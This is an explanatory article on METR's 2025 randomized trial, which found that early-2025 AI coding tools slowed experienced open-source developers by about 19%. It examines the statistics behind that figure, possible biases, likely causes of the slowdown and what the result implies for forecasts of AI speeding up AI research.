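# Developer productivity trials and what they imply for the automation of AI research

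## Why a coding trial bears on forecasts of AI research

Developer productivity trials measure whether programmers finish their work sooner with a given tool than without it. Several recent trials have tested AI coding tools, including a much-discussed one by METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the capabilities and potential dangers of AI systems. In that trial, sixteen experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish their tasks when they could use AI tools (Becker, Rush et al., *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). Afterwards, the developers believed the tools had cut their time by 20%.

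The developers used early-2025 tools to do ordinary maintenance, mostly on large, old open-source projects. The trial was not about AI research, but its result matters to AI forecasters because some forecasts of very capable systems assume that AI will soon speed up AI development, much of which is programming.

### The feedback loop

The idea goes back to at least 1964, when the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first machine smarter than a human would bring on an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, opens by quoting Good.

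*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version of the intelligence explosion argument, in which a feedback loop can start without a smarter-than-human machine. AI systems that are good at research tasks add to the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. Other technologies have fed back on themselves too, as when better chips run better chip-design software. This loop would differ in the share of the work involved, because as AI takes over more of the research, each advance speeds up a larger part of the next round. The loop is also quick, at least where it runs through software, meaning the data, algorithms, code and methods of AI research. A company can put an improved model to work on its own research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually takes years of construction and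 manufacturing.

Chan and colleagues give four frictions that could keep the loop from running away. Each further advance tends to take more research effort than the last, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and some processes are slow, such as training runs that can last three months or more. Researchers have tried to quantify the first friction with the returns to research effort, *r*, which captures whether research labour, once AI does all the research, would grow fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of new advances. If *r* is below 1, progress slows over time. At exactly 1 it keeps its pace, and above 1 it accelerates for as long as *r* stays there. The central estimates that Chan and colleagues cite lie between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress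 would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

Those conditions are very uncertain, and the estimates come from limited data. But *r* here describes the situation after full automation, and a 2025 trial of coding assistants offers little evidence about that. The trial is relevant to the period before that, when people still do the research and AI helps them. In one scenario from Toner and colleagues, AI's help begins as a small boost, say 20% over all-human research, then grows to tenfold, a hundredfold and a thousandfold. METR's trial tested for something close to that first small boost in a related field, software development, and found that AI slowed developers down.

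The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its expected date for the full automation of coding several years later in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), in significant part because it now expected smaller speedups before that point. It then moved the date earlier in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

### How much of AI research is programming

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, divides the making of a leading model into two broad kinds of work, engineering and research. Engineering is writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Research is deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. Toner and colleagues draw nearly the same line between the two main jobs at companies that build such models. Research engineers write and debug the code for experiments, watch for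 crashes, make things run more efficiently and build datasets. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas deserve computing power.

Toner and colleagues say that there is little data on how AI researchers divide their time. They cite one small study of AI researchers and engineers that sorted the work into six categories: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running experiments, analysing results, communication, and studying other people's work. Running experiments and analysing results look most like engineering. It is therefore fair to say that a large part of AI research is coding, though there is too little data to support a percentage. Coding also matters because researchers usually have to turn an idea for a better model into working code before they can find out whether it is any good.

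There are reasons to expect AI to automate this part of the job early. The work is digital and often has a clear measure of success, and AI companies know their own workflows better than anyone else's. They also have a motive that most industries lack, because they use their coding tools to build the next ones. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues wrote that AI systems produced most of the code inside the companies that build them, but that does not show how much sooner the research gets done.

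### What a randomized trial adds

Much of the evidence on AI and programming comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, usually scored automatically. They are easy to repeat and good for comparing models, but they miss parts of real work. Becker and colleagues point out that the tasks are typically self-contained, need little background knowledge and leave out qualities that a scoring program can't check. In SWE-bench, for example, a model gets a real codebase and a real bug report, and its fix counts as a success if it passes the project's tests. A maintainer may still reject that fix because it is badly documented or in the wrong place. Benchmarks also become less useful once models score close to full marks. Anthropic describes models going from low single digits on SWE-bench to near the maximum in two years, and grants that public benchmarks can't be used to measure how much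 AI is speeding up AI development.

Testimonials, by contrast, come from real work, but a programmer who reports saving time is comparing how long the work took with a guess at how long it would have taken without AI. In the podcast episode *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, host Patrick McKenzie told Becker, who co-led the trial, that a task he had expected to take eight hours took 37 minutes. Becker replied, half-jokingly, that he now had some reason to doubt McKenzie's self-reports, and added that he doubted his own.

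A randomized trial supplies the missing comparison by using chance to decide which people or tasks get the thing being tested. In METR's trial, developers listed their tasks first, and then something like a coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Easy and hard tasks therefore fall about equally on both sides, so if the average times differ by more than luck would explain, the permission to use AI is the likely cause. Listing the tasks beforehand also helps avoid a problem with earlier field studies, which counted lines of code or finished pieces of work. AI can raise those counts by making code wordier or by splitting one job into several. Becker also told McKenzie that a trial has no top score. It can still distinguish speedups of 1.2, 1.5 and 2 times after AI systems have reached the top score on a benchmark.

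METR wanted to measure developer productivity partly because AI tools might speed up the research that improves AI. In a progress report for the summer of 2025, METR (2025) described tracking this possible acceleration as "a top priority", and introduced the trial directly after. In an update the following February, METR (2026) called the tools' effect on developer productivity "an important input to AI R&D acceleration". Becker told McKenzie that METR wanted to know whether and when automated research might lead to very rapid improvement in AI, which it thinks could be destabilising. One simple way to watch for this would be to ask AI researchers how much faster they work with AI, but Becker took the trial as evidence against relying heavily on their answers.

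Many of METR's researchers thought that AI was advancing quickly, according to METR's (2025) post on how it presented the result. The slowdown also seemed at odds with METR's earlier finding that AI systems could complete longer and longer software tasks. Becker was still presenting the two findings together in March 2026, in the abstract of a talk at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). METR's staff considered leading with the developers' misjudgement of their own speed, which they regarded as more robust and more likely to hold elsewhere. They put the slowdown in the headline instead because they trusted the measurement and thought that "overestimate" alone would undersell the result.

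### Time change and speed factor

METR reports its result as a change in time, while forecasts of AI research usually deal in multiples of speed. The two are easy to mix up. Becker and colleagues admit in a note that their own use of "speedup" and "slowdown" is loose, since those words refer to rates and what they estimate is time. The definitions are:

$$\text{time change} = \frac{\text{average time with AI}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1$$

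$$\text{speed factor} = \frac{\text{average time without AI}}{\text{average time with AI}} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{time change}}$$

A job that takes 100 minutes without AI takes 119 minutes with a time change of +19%, so the speed factor is 100/119, or 0.84. With a time change of −20%, which the developers believed they had experienced, the job takes 80 minutes and the speed factor is 100/80, or 1.25. The percentage gain in speed is larger than the percentage cut in time, so a 20% cut makes work 25% faster and a 50% cut doubles its speed.

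METR's 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a 2% to a 39% increase in task time, or speed factors of 0.98 to 0.72. The economists and machine-learning experts METR surveyed had expected tasks to take almost 40% less time, a factor of about 1.6. A trial's results need this conversion before they can inform a forecast. For example, one simple model from the AI Futures Project uses the present speed factor for coding as one of its three inputs.

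### The argument in five premises

Getting from METR's 19% to a conclusion about the future of AI takes several steps, which people tend to run together. Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. AI tools slowed these skilled developers down.
2. The result holds beyond this group of people and projects.
3. It holds for later tools as well as for those of early 2025.
4. AI research resembles the work in the trial closely enough for the result to carry over.
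5. Unless AI makes researchers faster, AI progress will not accelerate soon.

If all five premises are true, forecasts that AI will speed up its own development in the near term are hard to defend. Any one premise could be false even if the other four are true, and the following sections test them. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all five are true would be about 33%. If any premise is false, the argument against the forecasts fails, but the forecasts gain no support from that.

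Becker and colleagues endorse the first premise but not the next three. They write that their data is not evidence against AI speeding up most developers, or against near-future systems speeding up these same developers on these same projects, and that they studied only software development. The second premise is also stronger than the argument needs. The thousands of researchers at leading AI companies matter most here, so the argument would still hold if AI sped up most of the world's programmers, provided that those researchers worked under conditions like the ones in the trial.

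Unlike the others, the fifth premise is one that no trial of individual speed could settle, because AI may contribute to research without making anyone quicker at a given task. An employee of a leading AI company told the Georgetown workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand environments for training future models, far more than he could have created by himself. Timing his ordinary tasks with and without AI would not measure this contribution.

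A sceptic could also use a weaker first premise, that the true effect in early 2025 was zero. That is a speed factor of 1.0, just outside METR's interval. The experts had expected a factor of about 1.6, and losing that gain matters more for a forecast that counts on early speedups than the further drop from 1.0 to 0.84. This weaker argument still depends on the other four premises.

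## How the 2025 trial measured a 19% slowdown

The first premise, that AI tools slowed these sixteen developers down, depends on how well METR measured their working time. The design is easiest to understand by following one task through the trial.

### One task from start to finish

A developer on stdlib, a large JavaScript library, needed to fix a bug in a function that splits text into sentences. Given "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!", the function returned three sentences, two of which were just an exclamation mark. The developer listed the bug as a task for the trial and forecast that the fix would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI, and the result was no AI. The developer recorded the screen while fixing the bug and submitted the new code as a pull request, a proposed change that another developer on the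 project usually reviews. The work took 24 minutes, and the review led to no further changes.

Becker and colleagues give this task as an example of the design. It also shows why a single task can't establish whether AI saves time. The fix took 24 minutes without AI, less than half the forecast time. If the task had been randomly assigned to allow AI and had still taken 24 minutes, the developer could have sincerely credited AI with saving more than half an hour.

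The sixteen developers completed 246 such tasks between February and June 2025, averaging about two hours each. Coin flips put 136 of the tasks in the AI-allowed group and 110 in the AI-barred group. (A fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about one time in ten.) On AI-allowed tasks, developers could use any tool they liked, or none if they didn't expect any to help. They mainly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On AI-barred tasks, they couldn't use generative AI, including language-model autocomplete, but they could still use search engines, some of which use AI. So the trial measured the effect of being allowed to use AI, which is slightly different from the effect of using it.

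On average, the developers had worked on their repository (the project's stored code and its history) for five years and had made 1,500 changes to it. METR paid them $150 an hour, with no bonus for finishing a task, because a bonus might have tempted them to split tasks up or lower their standards. The hourly rate gave them little reason to hurry, but it applied equally with and without AI.

For each task, developers reported how long they worked before submitting the code and how long they worked after the review, and the total was the sum of the two. Only active work counted, so a developer who waited three days for a reviewer and then spent 20 minutes on corrections reported 20 minutes for the second.

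### From task times to a percentage

The obvious way to get the time change is to compare the average times on the two sides directly, which gives +34%. METR's headline figure comes instead from a regression, a method for estimating how several things at once relate to an outcome:

$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta\,\mathrm{AI}_i + \delta \log \hat{T}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $T_i$ is the time task *i* took, $\mathrm{AI}_i$ is 1 if AI was allowed on the task by coin flip and 0 if it wasn't, $\hat{T}_i$ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the variation the other terms don't explain. Because the equation uses the logarithm of time, allowing AI multiplies task time by $e^{\beta}$, a change of $e^{\beta} - 1$. METR estimated $\beta$ at about 0.172, which gives an increase of 18.8%, or 19% rounded.

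The analysis includes the developers' forecasts because tasks ranged from minutes to hours of work, and most of that variation was unrelated to AI. Developers made their forecasts before the coin flip that decided whether they could use AI, so its result could not have influenced the forecasts. They were also reasonably good at telling big tasks from small ones. On tasks where AI was barred, forecast and actual times had a correlation of 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

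Without this control, an uneven split of large and small tasks can distort the result. Suppose that small tasks take 60 minutes without AI and large ones take 120, and that AI adds exactly 20% to both. The AI-barred side gets five small and five large tasks, which average 90 minutes. The AI-allowed side gets four small tasks, at 72 minutes each, and six large ones, at 144, which average about 115. Comparing the two averages gives a time change of +28%. The additional 8 percentage points arise because the AI-allowed side has six large tasks instead of five. An analyst who knows which tasks are large can compare tasks of the same size and recover the 20%.

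In METR's trial, the AI-allowed group also happened to get tasks with longer forecasts. Developers had forecast that these tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the AI-barred tasks. A gap of that size could easily arise by chance, but it still directly affects the raw averages. Becker and colleagues cite it as the reason the raw slowdown is 34% while the regression estimate is 19%.

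It turns out to be only part of the reason. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reran the regression on METR's public data, got the same +18.8%, and then calculated the time change in three other ways:

| Kind of average | Adjusted for forecasts | Not adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | +18.8% | +23.0% |
| Arithmetic mean | +24.0% | +33.7% |

A regression on logarithms compares geometric means, which give less weight to the few tasks that take very long than arithmetic means (ordinary averages) do. For example, suppose two tasks take 100 minutes each without AI, and with AI one takes 50 and the other 200. The total rises from 200 to 250 minutes and the arithmetic mean from 100 to 125, a time change of +25%. The geometric mean, the square root of 50 times 200, is still 100, a time change of zero, because halving one task's time and doubling the other's cancel out when multiplied.

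Adjusting for difficulty lowers the estimated slowdown from 34% to 24%, and switching from ordinary to geometric averages lowers it from 24% to 19%. Becker and colleagues note that the regression's result equals the ratio of ordinary averages only if the unexplained scatter is unrelated to AI. Lijo found somewhat more scatter on AI-allowed tasks (a standard deviation of 0.66 on the log scale, against 0.60), enough by itself to account for most of the gap between 19% and 24%.

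Both figures are defensible, but the 19% is the slowdown on a typical task, while the 24% is the increase in total hours. A forecaster estimating how AI changes total research time should probably use the 24%, which slightly lowers the speed factor, from 0.84 to 0.81. The uncertainty around each figure is much larger than the difference between them.

### How firm the figure is

The standard error of $\beta$, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance, was about 0.080. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.172 and converting back to percentages gives METR's interval of +2% to +39%. The lower end is barely above zero, as METR acknowledged in its post on how it presented the trial.

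How much to trust that lower end depends partly on how the analysis accounts for having only sixteen developers. One completed 28 tasks, another completed two, and the five most active completed 112 of the 246. Tasks by the same person tend to resemble each other, so 246 tasks from sixteen people reveal less about developers in general than 246 tasks from 246 people would.

Similarity among a developer's tasks matters less if the question is only whether AI slowed down these sixteen developers. METR randomized each task separately and didn't pick its developers at random from a larger population. Becker and colleagues use this argument to justify standard errors that treat the task, not the developer, as the unit. They also tried several methods that allow for similarity within developers. Most gave much the same confidence interval, and one that resampled developers and then their tasks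 gave a somewhat wider one.

Lijo recalculated the result with each developer left out in turn, using a method meant for small numbers of people, and got an interval of −0.2% to +41.6%. In simulated trials with sixteen workers, intervals from this method contained the true effect 95% of the time, as they should, while a common alternative managed 91%. By the stricter method, the slowdown just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. An interval starting at −0.2% reflects nearly the same evidence as one starting at +1.6%, but it would be misleading to call the result "significant" as if it were well past the threshold.

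The trial was too small for forecasts to treat 19% as a precise constant, and a true slowdown of 10% is well inside METR's confidence interval. Lijo calculates that the design had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the true effect was about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% slowdown as reliably would have taken around 1,350 tasks. With a standard error of 0.080, an estimate has to reach about +17% before the interval excludes zero, so if AI really added 10% to task times, any statistically significant slowdown the trial found would have been an overestimate.

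The day after METR published the trial, Recht (2025) called the error bars "made up" in *Are developers finally out of a job*. One objection was that the regression gives every developer the same multiplier. The effect did seem to vary, since METR estimated a slowdown for only about three quarters of the developers. But random assignment still lets the regression estimate an average difference when individual effects vary, so this objection does little to weaken the 19% as an average. Recht would have preferred a plain report of the mean and spread of times in each condition. That makes AI look worse, because it gives the raw +34%, with an interval of +9% to +64% by Lijo's method.

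The objection is stronger against reading the average as a claim about most tasks. Each developer did each task once, so nobody knows how long the stdlib bug would have taken with AI. The same two sets of times could arise if AI added a little time to almost every task, or if it saved time on most tasks and added a lot of time to a few. Lijo calculated that METR's data are consistent with AI having helped on as few as 3% of tasks or as many as 82%.

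Recht also asked METR to release the times for each task, and the data are now public. *Effect of AI on programming productivity* (Reinhart, 2025) presents them as a statistics exercise and suggests a hierarchical model, which lets the effect of AI differ between developers but pulls the estimates for those with few tasks towards the group average. This is sensible for a developer with two tasks, but no model can make up for a sample of only sixteen developers.

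### Possible sources of bias

Even a wide confidence interval accounts only for chance, not for flaws in the design, such as a measure of time that was biased against one condition. METR checked for several such flaws.

Developers chose their own tasks but committed to them before each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, a combination that METR later described as novel. This kept the work realistic and prevented developers from choosing tasks based on whether they could use AI. They could still do a more thorough job on the same bug when AI was allowed. On AI-allowed tasks, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work, although a difference that large could be due to chance (*p* = 0.16). If extra work had caused the slowdown, it should have been largest among developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks, but Becker and colleagues found a smaller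 slowdown among those developers than among the rest.

The trial relied on developers' own reports of how long each task took. The developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed, but these reports didn't require them to guess how long the work would have taken without it. METR could also check the reports against screen recordings. On tasks with both, the slowdown was 25% by the recordings' total length and 24% by the developers' reports. Any wishful reporting would more likely have understated the slowdown, since the developers thought AI was helping.

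About 12% of tasks had not been reviewed by the end of the study, so METR filled in their missing post-review time with the average for their group, either AI-allowed or AI-barred. It then tested two extreme alternatives, assuming an hour of corrections for every unreviewed task in one group and none in the other. The slowdown was 23% when the AI-allowed tasks got the hour and 14% when the AI-barred tasks did. An hour is far longer than actual corrections took, which averaged 15 minutes on AI-allowed tasks and 9 on AI-barred ones.

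If developers gave up on difficult tasks when they couldn't use AI, the AI-barred tasks they finished would be unusually easy, and the trial would overstate the slowdown. Developers failed to complete seven AI-barred tasks and six AI-allowed ones that they had committed to. Among developers who finished everything, the slowdown was 21%. Among those who finished all their AI-barred tasks, whether or not they finished the AI-allowed ones, it was 42%. That higher figure mostly reflects how unstable the estimate becomes in small subsets.

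Developers deliberately abandoned another 24 tasks, eleven of them because the work proved too hard. Those eleven should concern a reader, because controlling for forecast difficulty can't account for tasks that prove harder than their developers expected. The developers told METR that AI had nothing to do with their decisions, and METR's staff reviewed the abandoned tasks and agreed. That is reasonable evidence, but weaker than the check on reported times.

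METR found AI use in three of 54 recordings of tasks where AI was barred, at least one apparently by accident. Developers also used no AI in about 16% of the recorded tasks where it was allowed. Both make the two groups of tasks more alike, so they would normally shrink a real effect rather than create a false one. The rates are approximate because METR gave priority to shorter recordings. METR had also removed one developer from the trial for widespread cheating and excluded two others whose projects had paused development.

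Developers could do their tasks in any order, which Recht regards as a serious flaw. The usual analysis of a randomized trial assumes that the treatment of one task doesn't affect the time another task takes. Here it might, if a developer gets better at using Cursor with each AI-allowed task, or is already tired by the fourth task of the day. The learning effect is testable, and Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown when they left out up to the first eight AI-allowed tasks for each developer.

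Tiredness is harder to check. It could make AI look slow only if developers saved their AI-allowed tasks for when they were tired, perhaps because those tasks seemed less demanding. Tiredness that affected both kinds of task equally would only add noise. None of the developers reported saving tasks this way, but METR couldn't see their whole working day and doesn't rule it out.

METR tried other versions of the regression, including one that used the forecast of how long each task would take with AI and one that allowed for fixed differences between developers, and got similar results. It had also randomized 25 early tasks by a different procedure before switching to coin flips, and excluding them gives a slowdown of 20%. These checks make it unlikely that one arbitrary decision produced the result, but they can't show how much of it was luck, because they all use largely the same tasks and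 the same sixteen people.

The trial's design is mostly sound. Developers abandoned some tasks and chose the order in which they did them, which leaves some doubt, but either could account for the whole slowdown only if developers behaved in a fairly specific way. The first premise is probably true, though the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

### What another trial might have found

METR's interval covers the chance variation in this one experiment. It doesn't cover the variation that would come from running a similar trial with other developers, other projects or slightly different instructions. An outside reanalysis of METR's data tried to put a number on that second kind of variation, using a model of this form:

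$$y = \mu + u + e$$

Here *y* is the effect that a trial finds, on the log scale, and $\mu$ is the average effect across all comparable trials. The term *u* is the amount by which a trial's particular conditions move its true effect away from that average, and *e* is chance error within the trial. METR's standard error of 0.080 describes the typical size of *e*, but a single trial gives no information about the typical size of *u*. METR's result of 0.17 is as consistent with an average effect of 0.17 in a trial with typical conditions as with an average effect of −0.10, a speedup, in a trial whose conditions added 0.27.

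The size of *u* therefore has to come from other studies. The reanalysis took it from two collections of meta-analyses, which pool several trials of the same question. The medical collection had 276 meta-analyses, while the economic one had only six, covering 33 studies. The typical spread between trials was about 0.22 in medicine and 0.31 in economics. Both are far larger than METR's standard error, so once they are included in the model, they account for most of the uncertainty.

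With the economic figures, the 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) for the average effect ran from −55% to +193%. Across comparable trials, AI might on average cut task times by more than half or nearly triple them. The interval for the result of any single new trial was wider, at roughly −71% to +351%. The narrowest interval for the average effect, −29% to +70%, came from a version of the model that used the medical collection and also took from it how far average effects tend to lie from zero.

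These ranges are rough, mainly because their estimates of spread come from trials in medicine and economics. Those trials measure many kinds of outcome, and a spread of 0.3 in those outcomes need not mean a spread of 0.3 in the logarithm of programming time. The widest range also depends on just six meta-analyses. Its upper end is hard to believe, because developers who were free to stop using a tool would surely notice if it tripled their working time. But the ranges could also be too narrow, because AI tools can assist with one task and take over another completely, so their effects may vary more than those of most medical or economic treatments. Other trials of AI coding tools would be a better source for the spread than medicine, but they differ from METR's in many ways, which creates other problems.

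Even if the exact ranges are doubtful, the result for METR's own sixteen developers should be kept separate from the average across comparable trials. For METR's developers, the estimated slowdown stayed at about 19%, with an interval of roughly 2% to 39%. The probability of a slowdown in that trial was therefore above 97%, provided the measurement was sound. For the average across comparable trials, the probability of a slowdown was between 66% and 79%, depending on the assumptions. Someone confident that AI tools slowed METR's developers should therefore start out much less sure that they slow developers on average in comparable trials. Another trial with the same tools could find a speedup without either result being wrong.

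## Why the AI tools cost these developers time

METR's regression estimates how much longer the tasks took, but it can't show which parts of the work took more time. To find out, METR surveyed and interviewed the developers, studied their screen recordings, and compared groups of tasks. Several developers have also given their own accounts.

### Where the time went

METR paid people with programming experience to watch 128 of the recordings, 143 hours in all, and label what the developer was doing at a resolution of about ten seconds. The labels covered 27 activities, such as reading code, running tests and writing a prompt. METR then dropped recordings in which the developer had cheated, the video had failed for more than a tenth of its length, or the length differed by more than 20% from the time the developer reported. That left 84 hours of recordings from 74 tasks. Developers could use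 AI on 44 of those tasks.

When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and reading or searching for information, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. Their share of idle time also rose somewhat. Becker and colleagues estimate that developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and about 4% waiting for the AI. The recordings of the 74 tasks averaged 68 minutes, so a task of that length would include about six minutes of reviewing and cleaning up and three minutes of waiting.

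Comparing shares of time makes AI look more helpful than comparing minutes does, because tasks took longer overall with AI. Suppose a task grows from 100 minutes to 119, and coding falls from 30% of the time to 26%. The developer then spends about 31 minutes coding, one more than before. *Not So Fast* (Newman, 2025) accounts for this and finds that AI moderately reduced the time spent on research and coding, changed testing time little, and considerably increased idle time. Some of the reduction in coding time may come from how the work was labelled. When a developer kept most of the AI's code and then corrected it, the labellers counted the corrections as cleaning, not coding.

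In the same example, reviewing and waiting take about 15 minutes (13% of 119 minutes). That is less than the 19 minutes added, and any time saved on coding increases the loss left to explain, so prompting and idling probably account for a good part of the slowdown too.

These recordings are a biased sample of the trial. METR's researchers told Newman that many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns are missing, partly because the labellers started with the shorter videos. Developers also often didn't record small corrections after a review. The maintainer of jsdom, a project that reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript, had two AI-allowed tasks that each took more than four hours, against forecasts of 30 minutes and an hour. Long tasks like these were the least likely to be labelled, so the recordings are a better guide to the everyday delays from using AI than to the worst cases.

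### The five likely causes

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They judged five likely to have contributed and six unlikely, and found the evidence on the other ten unclear. They call the whole analysis speculative and warn against relying on any single piece of it.

One likely cause is over-optimism, which can keep people using a tool that slows them down. The developers were free to stop using AI at any time, but they had little reason to. They had forecast that it would cut their time by 24%, and at the end they still believed it had saved them a similar amount.

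Quentin Anthony, who worked on GPT-NeoX, a library for training language models, described how developers lose time with AI tools in an interview with the newsletter Engineering Enablement. A developer who has spent 30 minutes failing to get usable code from a model can either spend another 30 or accept that the time is lost and start from scratch. Anthony advises setting a limit, such as ten minutes. Burckhardt gives an example from the trial in *Using AI in the development of stdlib*. Cursor's agent wrote one automatic style check almost perfectly at the first attempt. On another, it kept trying without making progress, and Burckhardt kept prompting it when it would have been better to throw the code away.

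The developers misjudged AI's average effect, but they had some idea of which tasks suited it. On tasks where they expected AI to save the most time, roughly a third or more, METR found no slowdown. The less they expected AI to help, the larger the slowdown. They might therefore have avoided much of the lost time by using AI only for the most promising tasks.

Familiarity with the code is another likely cause, because a developer who can already do a task quickly has less time to save. For about the second half of the tasks, METR had developers rate their experience with that type of task and how much they would need to look up. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well and on tasks they could do from memory. In interviews, a developer using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves or shares code) for the first time thought the job would have taken three hours longer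 without AI, but another said an agent could never do better than the dedicated maintainer of a very specialised part of the code. In *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, Goedecke, an engineer who wasn't in the trial, finds familiarity the most convincing of METR's explanations. Goedecke can sometimes almost dictate a fix after reading the bug report.

Becker and colleagues call the evidence from the ratings moderate, which seems generous for a trial this small. Splitting all 246 tasks into two equal groups raises the standard error from 0.080 to about 0.113 for each group, and to 0.16 for the difference between them. AI would have to add about 2% to task times in one group and 39% in the other for the difference to be statistically significant. The gap would have to be even larger for the familiarity ratings, which cover only about half the tasks.

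The third likely cause is the size and complexity of the projects, which averaged about ten years old and 1.1 million lines of code. A larger project gives an AI tool more places to make a wrong edit, which the developer then has to find and undo. One developer lost time this way on a large refactoring, a reorganisation of code that shouldn't change what it does, and felt that AI had introduced as many errors as it fixed. METR's evidence on size is mainly such accounts and a comparison with earlier trials, which used smaller, newer projects but also differed from this one in other ways. Newman suggests that the tools may have contributed more to the problem than the models, since some tools saved money and time by limiting how much code they sent to the model.

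Unreliable output has better numbers behind it. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. After a rejection, they either tried another prompt or gave up and wrote the code themselves, and one spent at least an hour on a problem before reverting everything the AI had done. A simple break-even condition shows why the acceptance rate matters so much:

$$p\,s > c$$

Here *c* is the time one attempt takes, including the prompt, the wait and the review; *p* is the chance that the developer accepts the result; and *s* is the time an accepted result saves after any cleaning up. If an attempt takes five minutes and developers accept 44% of results, each accepted result has to save more than 11 minutes for AI to save time overall. If they accept 90%, six minutes is enough. These figures are only illustrative, because real suggestions range from a few words to whole files.

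Developers also had to work on the code they accepted. Every developer reported having to modify AI-generated code, 56% said they often had to make major changes, and 75% said they read every line. The jsdom maintainer used an agent to write large numbers of similar tests and was surprised by how badly it matched the style of the existing tests. With a carefully refined prompt, it could produce three or four good tests in a row before going wrong again. In another task, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept adding a constant that wasn't in the web specification, apparently because older parts of the specification had similar constants.

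The last likely cause is that the work depends on knowledge nobody has written down. One developer compared AI to a new contributor who doesn't know the right place to make a change. Another knew that an odd-looking line had to stay because older data depended on it, and found such knowledge very hard to explain to a model. Burckhardt thinks agents can easily do the first 80% of many tasks, but the rest depends on a developer's mental picture of the whole project. Leaving the early steps to an agent may also keep the developer from building that picture. METR's evidence for this cause comes entirely from what developers said.

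Unlike the jsdom maintainer, Burckhardt was impressed by how well the agent followed stdlib's very specific coding standards. One possible reason is that Burckhardt gave Cursor basic instructions about the project, while the jsdom maintainer set up no standing rules.

These five causes overlap, so the 19% can't be divided among them. An edit in the wrong file could result from a large codebase, an unreliable model or an unwritten convention, and an over-optimistic developer may then spend another half hour trying to get the AI to fix it.

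### Were the developers still learning?

Before the trial, 56% of the developers had never used Cursor. Its agent mode, in which the AI edits files and runs commands by itself, had become the default only in February 2025. Two days after METR published the result, the programmer Simon Willison argued in a blog post that AI tools take much longer to learn than most people expect. If so, the trial mainly measured the performance of developers who were still learning to use them.

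METR had checked whether experience with Cursor reduced the slowdown. Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed about as much as those who hadn't, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours of use. Only one developer was recorded as having more than 50 hours of experience, and Becker and colleagues estimated that this developer had a speedup of roughly 25%. Willison quoted their comment that this might mean Cursor has a high skill ceiling.

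A correction then removed most of that evidence. A second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed this developer down, so adding their tasks to the over-50-hours group reduces the group's estimated speedup from about 25% to roughly zero.

Nate Rush, one of Becker's co-authors, replied to Willison that some earlier trials had found speedups among developers who had no more experience with their tools than METR's developers had. Inexperience therefore doesn't explain why METR's result was different. More than 90% of METR's developers had prompted language models before, and most of the outside reviewers who mentioned experience before the result was known were concerned only about prompting. Rush also noted that long experience with AI could make people worse at programming without it. A trial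 would then find a larger speedup even if AI helped them no more than before. But Rush accepted that some skills may take hundreds of hours to develop, which the trial couldn't test.

Burckhardt strongly doubts that inexperience with Cursor mattered much, and the jsdom maintainer thought METR's short training was enough. Their opinions are useful, but both were judging their own competence, and developers in this trial had misjudged their own speed.

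METR found no clear learning effect, but as with the familiarity ratings, the groups were too small to show anything but large differences. The finding does make one version of Willison's argument unlikely, that a few dozen hours of practice would turn the slowdown into the almost 40% time saving experts had forecast. Practice could still help more gradually, or start to help only after hundreds of hours.

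A related dispute is whether the developers prompted the tools well enough. METR's researchers watched the recordings and thought the developers used Cursor about as well as they did themselves. METR also gave the developers feedback during the trial, such as reminders to point the agent to the relevant files. But Cursor normally generated no more than a few thousand tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) per request. A more expensive approach would have several agents attempt the same task and another model pick the best result. Becker and colleagues accept that such methods might have produced a speedup, and the trial provides no evidence either way.

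The Decoder (2025) reports that AI cut Anthony's task times by 38%. Good technique may explain part of this. Anthony recommends starting a new chat when a model begins to repeat itself, because irrelevant material from earlier in the conversation can confuse it. But luck could also account for much of the result, because Anthony did only ten tasks in the trial, five with AI allowed and five without. Estimates for individual developers were very uncertain, and METR's for another participant ranged from a 40% speedup to a 200% slowdown. Anthony told Engineering Enablement that the developers' overall slowdown had more to do with using models for unsuitable tasks than with the developers' ability.

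### More work, or easier work

Some of the added time may have gone into more thorough work. The main evidence is that developers wrote more code when AI was allowed, but that difference could be due to chance. METR's researchers also told Newman that automatically generated files can inflate line counts, and that they had looked at so many measures that at least one was likely to show a false difference. When they read the code, they noticed only slightly more tests and comments in the AI-allowed work. One developer said they wouldn't have put so much work into their project's Python tooling without AI, but others said AI didn't change what they built.

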